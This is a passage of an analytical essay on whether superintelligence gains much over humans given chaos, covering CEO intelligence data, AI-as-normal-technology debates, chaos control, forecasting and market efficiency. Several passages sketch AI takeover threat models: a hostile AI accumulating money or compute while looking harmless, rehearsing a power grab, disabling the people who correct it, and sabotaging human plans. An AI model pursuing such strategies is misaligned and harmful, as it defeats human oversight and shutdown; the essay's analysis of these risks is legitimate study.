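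Their classification of jobs is also open to question. A reader of the essay objected that science often depends on long-range plans, citing the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The reader also suggested that many companies think mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election.

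The leadership scores suggest another explanation for the pattern. Heads of large firms have the highest average leadership score of any group in the table, while academics are near the bottom. Companies that want a boss with both intelligence and leadership ability have to compromise, because the two scores are only weakly correlated (0.34 among Swedish men) and few people are exceptional in both. AI Impacts made a similar point about charisma. Companies might therefore gain a great deal from a more intelligent boss and still turn down the most intelligent candidates because they lack other qualities.

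*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the same army tests and data on about 26,000 chief executives to measure how much each trait counts in predicting which men become one. Personality traits had a weight of 58%, intelligence 31% and height 12%. The median head of a large company, defined as one with more than 10 billion kronor in assets (about 1.3 billion dollars), had a higher intelligence score than 83% of men and a higher personality score than 92%. On the three traits combined, he was ahead of 95%.

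Other results from the same study are more favourable to Barak and Edelman. Male managers who had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company, but never became one, outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. Among the heads, the traits explained little of the difference in pay, and even less of the difference in how firms behaved under different bosses. Unmeasured skills or luck must account for most of these differences. But pay rose with the traits in nearly a straight line, with no obvious sign that companies stopped paying more for more ability. Pay and company results are also poor measures of judgement, because the most able executives tend to get the largest and most difficult jobs.

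All these men's scores lie within the human range, so we cannot use them to predict how well a company would do under a mind far above it. To show that people are already near the limit, we would need evidence that the benefit of intelligence levels off just above the human maximum, and occupational averages do not provide it.

AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero. It thinks that people with narrow AI tools probably could not compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable and because intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic situations. I find nothing in the Swedish data that rebuts either reason.

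### Power, intelligence and tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view through a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually, and expect people to remain in control of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already superintelligent compared with people who lived before technology. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could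 build on centuries of other people's discoveries, and they see no need to suppose he was cleverer.

From this, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few important tasks are like this. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people can automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole.

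Chess suggests how such partnerships can end. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer had anything to add. A person who can always copy an AI's answer can do at least as well as the AI, but that doesn't show that the person contributes anything. The argument also assumes that the AI is willing to help, which people who worry about losing control of AI doubt.

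Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person has to approve each action an AI system takes, either the approval becomes a formality or a less safe competitor that skips it wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, which let people supervise a system without checking everything it does. The firm with AI advisers looks less stable than Barak and Edelman suggest, because such competition could push its executive to delegate more and more.

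*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a direct reply from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. It compares the attack on the concept of intelligence to a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), which claims to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define, since a long, thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, and a person and the train they are standing on are together, in some sense, larger than either alone. People can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. The AI Futures Project argues that, similarly, it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

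The analogy is a good answer to the complaint that superintelligence is incoherent. It doesn't show whether people with AI tools could keep up, which depends on how large the difference becomes and who controls the tools.

The AI Futures Project also disputes the idea that institutions will be slow to trust AI. It argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. This is weak evidence against Barak and Edelman's prediction that company boards would not blindly trust an AI CEO, because many doctors use the AI as an advisor, asking it to look for mistakes in a treatment plan they have already written. However, this use spread without much permission from hospitals.

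The two groups later set out their differences together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate rapidly around when AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement. Many of their disagreements about tools follow from this one, because people have more time to adapt to a new tool if the next one is years away.

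### Two predictions about the human limit

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about headroom. In many areas, they argue, most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random, and people are already close to the best possible performance. They offer two predictions:

- **Forecasting:** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They hold this particularly for teams of humans, and especially if the humans have simple automated tools.
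- **Persuasion:** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is bolder than anything in Barak and Edelman's essay, because they expect trained people to compete with AI using simple tools or none, while Barak and Edelman assume people have powerful AI. If the prediction is wrong, people might still keep up by using the better forecaster themselves, so its failure would not refute Barak and Edelman's argument.

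The persuasion prediction is narrow enough that an AI could be far better than any human at changing opinions or selling shoes without refuting it. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier tests because participants lost nothing, or only a small amount, by changing their minds, such as a £20 bonus they gave up to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so success in such a test does not show that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous or ruinous.

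Narayanan and Kapoor admit that neither prediction is fully precise, because they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses. Forecasters often state probabilities that are too high or too low, and persuaders lose patience. If an AI outperformed human persuaders only because it never tired of arguing, they might not count the difference as meaningful, even though the effect on the person persuaded would be the same.

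The essay does not measure how close people are to the limit in predicting elections or in persuasion. Forecasts of partly random events can still improve, as weather forecasts did, so experiments are needed to find out whether these areas are different.

### Longer tasks since 2022

Barak and Edelman had another reason to expect AI to stay mainly short-term: they thought it would be hard to train for anything else. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, one serious mistake along the way can prevent the system from ever reaching it. Suppose each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of getting through *H* steps is

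(1 − *p*)^*H*.

With a 5% risk of failure at each step, the system completes a 10-step task about 60% of the time but a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time, so it has almost no successes to learn from on the longer task. A company also cannot undo a failed product launch the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

By the same formula, if training on shorter tasks cuts the risk of failure at each step from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 61%. When the risk at each step, *p*, is small, a system has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/*p* steps, so halving the risk doubles that length. Real tasks are less uniform, and an agent can sometimes recover from a mistake, but steady gains in reliability could still rapidly increase the length of task that AI can do.

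Those lengths have grown quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

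Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that there is "mounting evidence" of agents working for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no human help. They and three colleagues wrote this in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, when discussing Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They were unimpressed by much of the claim, because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and Google did not say clearly how many attempts the agents had needed. Google also reported no check for copied code, although simple operating systems are a common student project with many public examples. They still counted the result as further evidence that agents can keep making progress without getting stuck.

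This progress weakens the claim that long tasks are out of reach, but Barak and Edelman would still call most of this work short-term. Agents may spend many hours building an operating system, but they can check the result by running it. Barak and Edelman also predicted that systems trained on short-term objectives might act over long periods once in use. A much closer test of their view than sixteen hours of checkable work would be whether an AI could run a company for several years and outperform a human executive with equally good AI advisers.

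## The reply that an agent need not predict everything

An AI that ran a company for several years would not have to forecast those years before it started. It could make a decision, watch what happened and change course, as human executives do. Many replies to the argument from chaos start from this observation, but they rely on several separate arguments, some much better than others.

### How far people are from the limit

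Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to conclude that people are close to them. He argues that biology constrains human intelligence. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, the brain uses a great deal of energy, signals travel slowly along neurons, and wiring takes up a larger share of a brain as it grows. These constraints are unrelated to how much a better mind could learn, so it would be a coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at the level where they hold humans.

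Sotala expects the returns to intelligence to diminish sharply at some point, but he thinks nobody knows whether that point is near the human level. Returns may also have been diminishing all along while staying large enough for evolution to keep favouring more intelligence.

Within the human range, the benefits of greater ability seem to continue a long way up. Sotala cites an American study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people for decades. Among those in the top 1% for ability, 32% of the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter, and 7.5% earned patents, compared with 3.8%. In a group selected as the top one in 10,000, 19% earned patents. But people compete for doctorates and patents, and these figures don't measure how far ahead anyone can predict.

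Sotala also describes a human weakness that a machine might not share. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people who imagine how a situation will unfold can usually handle about three causes and six steps. One professor forecast Poland's change to a market economy fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. Less sophisticated experts named two of those factors and mostly followed their ideology. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government's promises to close unproductive factories ruthlessly. Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution as a fourth factor might have improved the forecast considerably. A machine could keep track of far more factors and correct its model after each mistake.

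The biological argument considers only a single brain, but people forecast with satellites, computers and large organisations, whose size isn't limited by the birth canal. Weather services already run simulations with far more variables than anyone could hold in mind, and the best forecasts reach more than half of the estimated two-week limit. Sotala is right that the existence of a limit on prediction doesn't mean that people are near it, but the distance has to be measured in each field from the best that people can do with their tools. He cautiously concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence and that nobody can rule out its doing so quickly.

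### Whether the argument proves too much

According to the argument from chaos, planning is limited because prediction is limited. This reasoning applies to people as well as machines, so it would imply that people cannot achieve much by planning. But people have landed on the moon and live through the winter in Antarctica, which is why writers on LessWrong have complained that the argument proves too much.

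A defender can repair the argument by adding that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and that only chaos is left. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that human science is almost finished. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), an article from the American Economic Association, reports that five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. The atmosphere therefore still held useful regularities in 1980 that people had not yet found.

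Heninger and Johnson do not need such a strong premise, since they claim only that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems. People may have succeeded by using the regularities that were easiest to find, leaving ones that are harder to find and less useful. This is compatible with moon landings and further scientific progress. Weather forecasting offers some support for it, since forecasters cannot repeat the fivefold gain since 1980 if the limit is about two weeks. So the complaint answers Guinn's sweeping conclusion well, but it does not refute this more careful claim.

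### Choosing a predictable route

Skilled pinball players keep the ball where its motion is easy to predict, and a machine with a choice of plans could similarly favour those with predictable results. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that people forecast the weather as well as they can, but also find ways to cope with whatever comes. Engineers design bridges to survive any wind below a certain speed, without knowing when the wind will blow. A government can reduce hurricane damage by ending subsidies for houses on exposed coasts, even if it can't predict where the next hurricane will land.

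Another reader argued that the owners of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would ask it for plans and would have no reason to ask for impossible predictions. A competent planner would reject any plan that depended on one.

An engineer can sometimes make an unstable system predictable by changing it. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls at the slightest disturbance, and nobody can predict which way. But if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright. This works without measuring where the pendulum is or which way it is leaning.

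However, an agent cannot always find a predictable route. Some goals require a specific outcome in a chaotic system, such as dry weather on a particular afternoon next spring. Other people can also make a predictable route unpredictable. To keep games exciting, pinball designers make some ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and the table becomes chaotic again. Business rivals have stronger motives than pinball designers, and a firm that makes easy profits in a stable market tends to attract competitors who make the market less stable.

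People may also be using most of the predictable routes already. If so, a machine that stayed on them would gain little from its extra intelligence. The pinball example cannot settle this, because it shows only that skill can matter in a game that contains chaos.

### Steering instead of forecasting

An agent steers when it brings about an outcome by acting, observing the result and correcting, instead of forecasting the whole path in advance. Guinn's own equation for a moving object shows how much this can change. It was

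*x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − 1)² − 1.9,

with positions in metres. A forecaster who knows the starting position only to the nearest millimetre soon loses track of it. If the object starts at 0.501 instead of 0.5, it reaches 0.60 on the ninth jump instead of 0.29.

Somewhere in its range there is a position from which the object would jump to exactly the same place. To find it, we solve *x* = *x*² − 1.9, which gives

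*x** = (1 − √8.6) / 2 ≈ −0.966.

(The equation has another solution near 1.966, but the object never gets that far once it is moving chaotically.) This fixed point is unstable. If the object is a small distance *e* away from it, the distance after the next jump is

−1.93*e* + *e*².

The error nearly doubles with each jump and changes sides, and before long the object is wandering over its whole range again.

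Suppose an agent can measure *e* before each jump and give the object a small push afterwards. A push of 1.93 × *e* cancels the first term and leaves only *e*², so an error of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0001 after one jump and to 0.00000001 after two. The largest push required is 1.93 × 0.01, or just under 0.02. So once the object is within about a centimetre of the fixed point, an agent that can move it by only two centimetres can hold it there indefinitely. Without the pushes, the object would roam over more than three and a half metres.

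Imperfect measurements do much less harm here than in a forecast. If every measurement may be wrong by a millimetre, each push may be wrong by about two millimetres, and the object stays within roughly that distance of the fixed point. The errors do not build up, because each new measurement includes the effects of the last mistake. A forecaster with the same instrument would have lost track of the object by the ninth jump.

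The agent still has to get the object close to the fixed point. It could wait, since the object wanders to within a centimetre of that point about once every few hundred jumps, or it could aim. From 0.5, the first jump takes the object to −1.65. If the agent then pushes it by −0.0039, about four millimetres, the object lands less than a millimetre from the fixed point six jumps later. To choose that push, the agent has to forecast six jumps, and it has to place the object to within about a tenth of a millimetre. In this example a better forecaster gains a lot, because a short forecast replaces a wait of hundreds of jumps. Such a small push is enough because the system magnifies small changes, which is also why long forecasts fail.

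In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) turned this idea into a general method. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating orbits. The controller chooses the most useful one, waits until the system passes close to it, and then makes small adjustments to something it can control, such as a voltage, to keep the system there. It can estimate what it needs from a record of the system's past behaviour, without knowing the system's equations. *Improved control of delayed measured systems* gives the rule for a system with one variable, where the adjustment is proportional to the distance from the fixed point, as in the example above.

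Ott and colleagues thought chaos could be a great advantage to a designer. Small adjustments to a system that repeats the same cycle can change that cycle only slightly. In a chaotic system, equally small adjustments can select any of many different orbits, so the same machine could serve several purposes.

Ott and colleagues also studied how the method can fail. The smaller the adjustments the controller may make, the longer it usually has to wait for the system to come close enough to its target orbit to be controlled. Random disturbances do no lasting harm if they are small enough, but a larger one can knock the system away from that orbit, and then the controller has to wait again. They simulated this with the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables. The system stayed near its target most of the time, with occasional bursts of chaos that became rarer when they reduced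 the noise.

In the same year, experimenters used the method outside a computer, on a thin metal ribbon in a magnetic field, and switched the ribbon between two orbits at will. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth--Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) considers using the same kind of control to keep a spacecraft near a point that follows the moon around its orbit.

### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

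People who favour steering over forecasting sometimes quote the mathematician John von Neumann as saying that what we cannot predict, we shall control. The attribution appears to be second-hand. In *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled, almost forty years later, a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. In Dyson's account, von Neumann said that computers would predict the stable processes in the weather and that people would control the unstable ones by making small disturbances in the right places. The popular version is more general than Dyson's account.

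Von Neumann had hopes of this kind. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he expected people to begin intervening in the atmosphere and climate within a few decades.

His hopes for deliberate control have mostly gone unfulfilled. From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them. Some weakened, but researchers later saw the same changes in untreated hurricanes. Cloud seeding can produce some extra snow or rain when suitable clouds are already present, but this is far short of steering a storm.

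Dyson blamed chaos for the failure. He argued that people can generally neither predict nor control a chaotic motion, because a small disturbance only turns it into a different chaotic motion. Two years later, Ott and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic for simple systems. But the atmosphere has so many variables that it practically never returns close to an earlier state, so a controller could wait forever for the right moment. It would also need to observe small motions all over the world, and even a superintelligence that knew exactly where to push on them would need some means of doing so.

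### When short forecasts are enough

People can often adapt to surroundings they cannot control. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) examines how valuable long-range forecasts are to someone who can keep adjusting a decision as new information arrives.

Millner and Heyen set out the model in a 2018 draft. In each period a planner chooses a number *X*, which might be a factory's output or the level of a tax. Conditions at the time determine the best possible choice, θ. The planner's loss in that period is

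½(*X* − θ)² + ½α(*X* − *X*_old)²,

where *X*_old is the previous choice and α sets the cost of changing it. Because the formula squares the size of the change, one large, sudden change costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. That gives the planner a reason to look ahead and start moving early. In every period it also receives new forecasts of all future conditions.

If changing *X* costs nothing, the planner can ignore the distant future and deal with each period when it comes, so short-range forecasts are a perfect substitute for long-range ones. If changing *X* is extremely expensive, the planner leaves it alone whatever the forecast. At intermediate costs, the planner's best choice is a weighted average of its old choice and the expected best choices for the present and every later period.

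The weights fall quickly with distance. Millner and Heyen regard α = 3 as a fairly large cost, because the planner then adjusts to less than a tenth of the variation in conditions. If the planner also values each period 5% less than the one before it, their formula gives these weights:

| What the planner takes into account | Weight |
|---|---|
| Its previous choice | 58% |
| Expected conditions now | 19% |
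| Expected conditions one period ahead | 11% |
| Expected conditions five periods ahead | 1% |

These weights leave out part of an early forecast's value, because information about a distant period stays useful as that period gets closer. Millner and Heyen find that, when very small improvements are considered in isolation, a forecast of the distant future can be worth more than one of the near future if uncertainty grows fast enough with distance. But the planner will usually receive later forecasts of the same period, which make the early one less necessary. After allowing for this, they conclude that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy, even when changes are expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

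Their result is good evidence that a short forecast horizon need not severely limit a planner. But the model makes planning easier in two ways. No mistake is final, because the planner takes the loss and gets another chance in the next period. The planner's choices also do not affect the conditions it faces, so no one reacts to what it does.

### Where steering breaks down

Steering needs repeated observation, some means of acting and enough time to correct. Guinn's equation shows why observation matters. Suppose the agent holds the object near the fixed point with measurements accurate to a millimetre, then stops watching for five jumps. An error of one millimetre grows to nearly three centimetres. Correcting it would then take a push of about five centimetres, and the agent can manage only two.

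Late information causes a similar problem, which prediction can help solve. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) dealt with systems that change as fast as a controller can measure and respond, or faster. Their method calculates each adjustment one or more cycles before the controller has to apply it, and they tested it in simulations on the Hénon map. The forecast only has to cover the delay, however long the agent keeps steering. Better forecasts can therefore make up for slower reactions, and vice versa.

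Machines can react much faster than people, but speed helps only if there is something new to observe. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would still have to wait months for a crop to grow, and perhaps years to see the effects of a new law.

Some decisions allow no correction. The AEA article gives the example of farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and cannot change them if the weather turns out badly. People in that position need long-range forecasts. An AI that tried to seize power might also get only one chance, because a failed attempt would reveal its intentions and people could shut it down. It could rehearse parts of the plan in simulation and spend years acquiring money or computing power in ways that looked harmless, correcting its mistakes as it went. But the attempt itself would still depend on predictions it had never been able to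 test openly.

Steering is also harder against an opponent. Say a second agent wants to drive the object away from the fixed point and can push it after every jump. If its pushes are no larger than one centimetre, the first agent can undo each of them with its own two-centimetre pushes. But if they are 1.1 centimetres, each correction falls slightly short, the shortfall nearly doubles with every jump, and the object escapes after about ten jumps. So the opponent needs only a little more than half the first agent's strength, and it can succeed without forecasting anything, as long as it knows which side of the fixed point the object is on.

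A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same point about contests between minds. People who watch a situation closely and respond quickly can compensate for the actions of a much more intelligent agent. They can also make some of their decisions at random, so that the agent cannot anticipate them. The reader allowed two exceptions. The agent might disable the people who were correcting its actions, or it might set up something, perhaps a company or a political movement, that kept working towards its goal and repaired itself without further help.

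A machine would also have the advantage that the equation gives an opponent. If disrupting a delicate system is easier than keeping it stable, a hostile AI might find it easier to wreck people's plans than to carry out an elaborate plan of its own.

### Winning without foresight

In a contest, an agent only has to do better than its opponents, and it may manage that while predicting very little. The standard example is chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that nobody could predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish without being at least as good at chess. Yet anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat an ordinary player. According to the page, the same will be true of AI in the real world, so smarter systems will be harder to predict in detail but more certain to reach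 their goals.

That example is about what people can predict, but the program also chooses its moves without advance knowledge of its opponent's. It looks for a move that will leave it in a good position even after the strongest reply, and a weaker reply leaves it in a better one. It doesn't need a theory of the opponent's personality or a forecast of how the game will go.

Skill also helps in many contests that involve luck. Sotala mentions poker and warfare as fields where a skilled person does better on average but can still lose a given contest. A poker player who cannot predict the next card may still win steadily over a year against opponents who cannot predict it either.

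Chess favours the machine, however. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can examine millions of positions before it moves. The two sides also start with equal forces. A perfect player with only a king could not checkmate a beginner. Outside chess, people start with nearly all the resources. They own the factories, command the armies and control the electricity supply. An AI has only what people give it or what it acquires, and its opponents may have AI too.

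So a machine could win without long foresight, but we can't infer from chess whether its advantage would be large enough to overcome a poor starting position. We can be confident that an AI will achieve its goals only if we know it is better at steering events than the people who oppose it, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it would be.

### Plans that depend on exact reactions

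Both sides reject the idea that a machine could take over the world by precisely foreseeing a long chain of human reactions. Heninger and Johnson argue that if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people and to control them precisely for long. One critic who commented on their essay agreed that chaos matters for predicting a particular person's exact thoughts and actions hours or days ahead, but called such prediction "a crazy thing to expect anyway". The critic doubted only that chaos made human-level AI harder to build.

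Simple arithmetic shows why such plans are so fragile. Suppose a plan depends on 50 human reactions in a row, and the machine can predict each with 90% confidence. The chance that all 50 go as planned is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Now suppose the machine can watch each result and try each step up to three times, with the same chance of success each time. The chance of getting past any one step rises to 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 50 rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%.

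The second plan needs no better predictions than the first, only the chance to try again. But it depends on failed attempts doing no damage and putting nobody on guard. That might be realistic for a salesperson with thousands of potential customers, but much less so for a machine that has to win over one suspicious person who can switch it off.

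## How predictable markets are, and what a small advantage is worth

Markets are hard to predict in a way that the weather is not, because acting on a forecast of a price changes the price. A trader who expects a $10 share to be worth $12 next week will buy it today, which pushes the price up. If enough people act on the same forecast, the price reaches $12 at once and nobody else can profit. AI Impacts expects that markets are partly chaotic too, but considers it more useful to call them anti-inductive. Traders look for patterns in prices and act on them, so a pattern tends to disappear once enough people know about it.

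*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoyed Super Mario Bros., but the people selling to him have heard of the game too. If one hedge fund had heard of it before anyone else, the fund would have rushed to buy shares, and its purchases would have raised the price until it could no longer profit from what it knew.

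### Efficient markets

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that market prices already reflect the available information, so traders cannot systematically profit from it. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2010) describes the hypothesis's three traditional forms. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, and the strong form adds private information, so that even a company's accountant could not profit from seeing the earnings early. Maymin cites a 2007 survey in which only 8% of about 650 finance professors generally disagreed that the US stock market is efficient in the weak sense.

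An efficient price can still be wrong, as long as nobody can tell in which direction. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that "inexploitable prices" would have been a better name, and points out that a price can be inexploitable for one trader but not for another. Today's prices might therefore be efficient relative to every human trader and still contain errors that a superintelligence could predict. It also gives markets as a real example of something more accurate than almost any individual. But a market's accuracy comes from thousands of competing traders with money at stake, so it's weak evidence that a single machine would be as hard to outguess in other fields.

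The efficient market hypothesis is hard to test. A fund that earns 15% when the market earns 10% may have skilful managers, or it may have taken larger risks that happened to pay off. To tell which, a researcher needs a model of what a fund with the same risks would normally earn. If the fund earns more than the model predicts, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, and it affects every test of an AI trader.

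### Why some errors remain in prices

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot be perfectly efficient if information is costly. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) summarises their reasoning that if prices were fully informative, no trader would have a reason to pay for information, and then prices could not be fully informative. Prices must therefore contain enough errors for traders to earn back what they spend looking for them.

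Suppose finding a kind of pricing error takes $100,000 a year in research, and trading on it would earn only $50,000. Human traders would ignore it. A machine that could do the same research for $1,000 would make a good profit, until other machines did the same and competition pushed the earnings down towards $1,000. On this argument, a trader far more able than the rest can profit from errors that others sensibly ignore, but it gains most before equally able traders appear.

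Maymin reaches a similar conclusion from computer science. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find.

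To apply this to trading, Maymin considers a record of *n* past price changes, each up or down. For each one, a trader could have bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stayed out, so there are 3^*n* possible strategies. Checking whether one strategy would have made money takes a single pass through the record, but checking all of them soon becomes impossible as *n* grows. One of these strategies always fits the past perfectly, so Maymin's formal version allows only fixed rules based on the last few price changes. He concludes that if P and NP differ, markets are not efficient, and that they become less efficient as the records get longer.

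The same arithmetic limits a superintelligence. Each additional price change triples the number of strategies, so a trader with a million times as much computing power as its rivals could exhaustively search only 12 more price changes (3¹² is about 530,000). As with the forecast horizon in a chaotic system, an exponential improvement produces a linear gain. To do better, a trader would need good ideas about where to look instead of searching exhaustively.

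Maymin's argument explains how patterns could stay hidden, but it doesn't establish that they exist. If price changes were random, there would be no patterns to find, however hard anyone searched. He does report that strategies based on recent trends earned more where more data was available, as his theory predicts. He also cites research showing that patterns usually weaken after publication.

### How far ahead a trader needs to see

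A trader can profit from short forecasts without being able to predict prices years ahead. If a share rises or falls by 1% each day, independently of earlier changes, uncertainty about its price grows with the square root of time, so it is roughly 50 times as large after ten years, or about 2,500 trading days, as after one day. Always knowing the next day's change, but nothing beyond it, would hardly improve a trader's ten-year forecast, because the trader would know only one of the 2,500 changes. But by betting on every rise and fall, the trader could multiply their money about 12 times in a year of 250 trading days, before costs.

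A correct long-range forecast can also fail to make money. Someone who correctly predicts that a bubble will burst within five years, and bets on the fall by selling borrowed shares, can go bankrupt in the second year if prices keep rising. An investor who forecasts nothing can make money by holding a fund that tracks the whole market, so tests of trading skill need to compare returns with an index.

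### What being right 51% of the time is worth

No real trader knows tomorrow's price, but a very small advantage can be enough. Suppose a trader makes bets at even odds and wins each one with probability *p*. If it stakes a fraction *f* of its capital each time, the average growth in the logarithm of its wealth per bet is

*p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*).

This is largest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, a result known as the Kelly criterion. With *p* = 0.51, the trader should stake 2% of its capital, and the growth per bet is

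0.51 × ln(1.02) + 0.49 × ln(0.98) ≈ 0.0002.

After 10,000 independent bets, a trader who is right 51% of the time has typically multiplied its capital by e², or about 7.4. The exponent rises with the square of the advantage, so a trader who is right 52% of the time would typically multiply its capital by e⁸, or about 3,000.

Luck still matters a great deal over 10,000 bets. The standard deviation of the logarithm of wealth is also about 2, so the trader who is right 51% of the time has roughly a 16% chance of ending with less than it started with. An observer would also need to see about 10,000 bets before a 51% success rate was two standard errors above chance.

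### Why the gain is smaller in practice

Bets on different shares usually aren't independent, because most shares rise and fall with the whole market. Suppose the trader makes its 10,000 bets in daily batches of 100, and the results of any two bets in a batch have a correlation of 0.1. Each batch is then worth only about nine independent bets. Even if the trader adjusts its stakes perfectly, the 10,000 bets typically raise its capital by about 20%, compared with 640% if they were independent. If it ignored the correlation and kept staking 2% on each bet, it could lose all its capital in one day.

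Trading costs can remove the advantage. If a share moves 1% a day, predicting its direction correctly 51% of the time earns an average of 0.02% of the amount traded, before costs. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, assumes that each order costs at least 0.05%, so buying and then selling costs at least 0.1%.

Large orders cost more, because they move the price against the trader. In Wang's model, this extra cost is the share's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of a normal day's trading. If *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the value of the shares that normally change hands in a day and σ is the volatility, the expected profit is

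*Q* × (expected gain − σ × √(*Q*/*V*)).

Suppose a share has a volatility of 2% and daily trading of $1 billion, and a forecast would earn 0.2% on a small order. An order of $10 million is 1% of the day's trading, so it moves the price by 0.2% and cancels the whole advantage. The most profitable order is about $4.4 million, which earns about $3,000 before other costs, including the cost of selling. A trader with $10 billion therefore cannot earn more from this forecast than a trader with $10 million. The exponential growth in the betting calculation stops once the trader is large enough to affect prices, and further growth requires more forecasts or better ones.

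Rivals with similar systems reduce the profit further. If ten traders have the same forecast, and each chooses its best order given what the others do, the formula gives each of them about $86. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) documents this kind of crowding among thousands of accounts that all used the same language model to trade newly created cryptocurrencies. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Over three weeks, the accounts' holdings also became more alike, although their owners had given them different instructions.

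### What quantitative funds and machine learning have achieved

Some traders have beaten the market for decades. The best-known example is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades on statistical patterns. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund earned an average of about 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. Robert Mercer, an executive at the firm, said it was right 50.75% of the time. With that accuracy, a gain of 66% would take about 4,500 independent bets at even odds each year, or 18 every trading day.

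Luck is not a plausible explanation for thirty years of such returns, even though people remember Medallion because it succeeded. The fund is therefore strong evidence against perfectly efficient markets. It also illustrates the limit on how much money such a strategy can manage, since Renaissance closed it to outside investors and has kept it to roughly $10 billion by paying out the profits. Most professional investors do much worse, and most actively managed funds lag the broad market.

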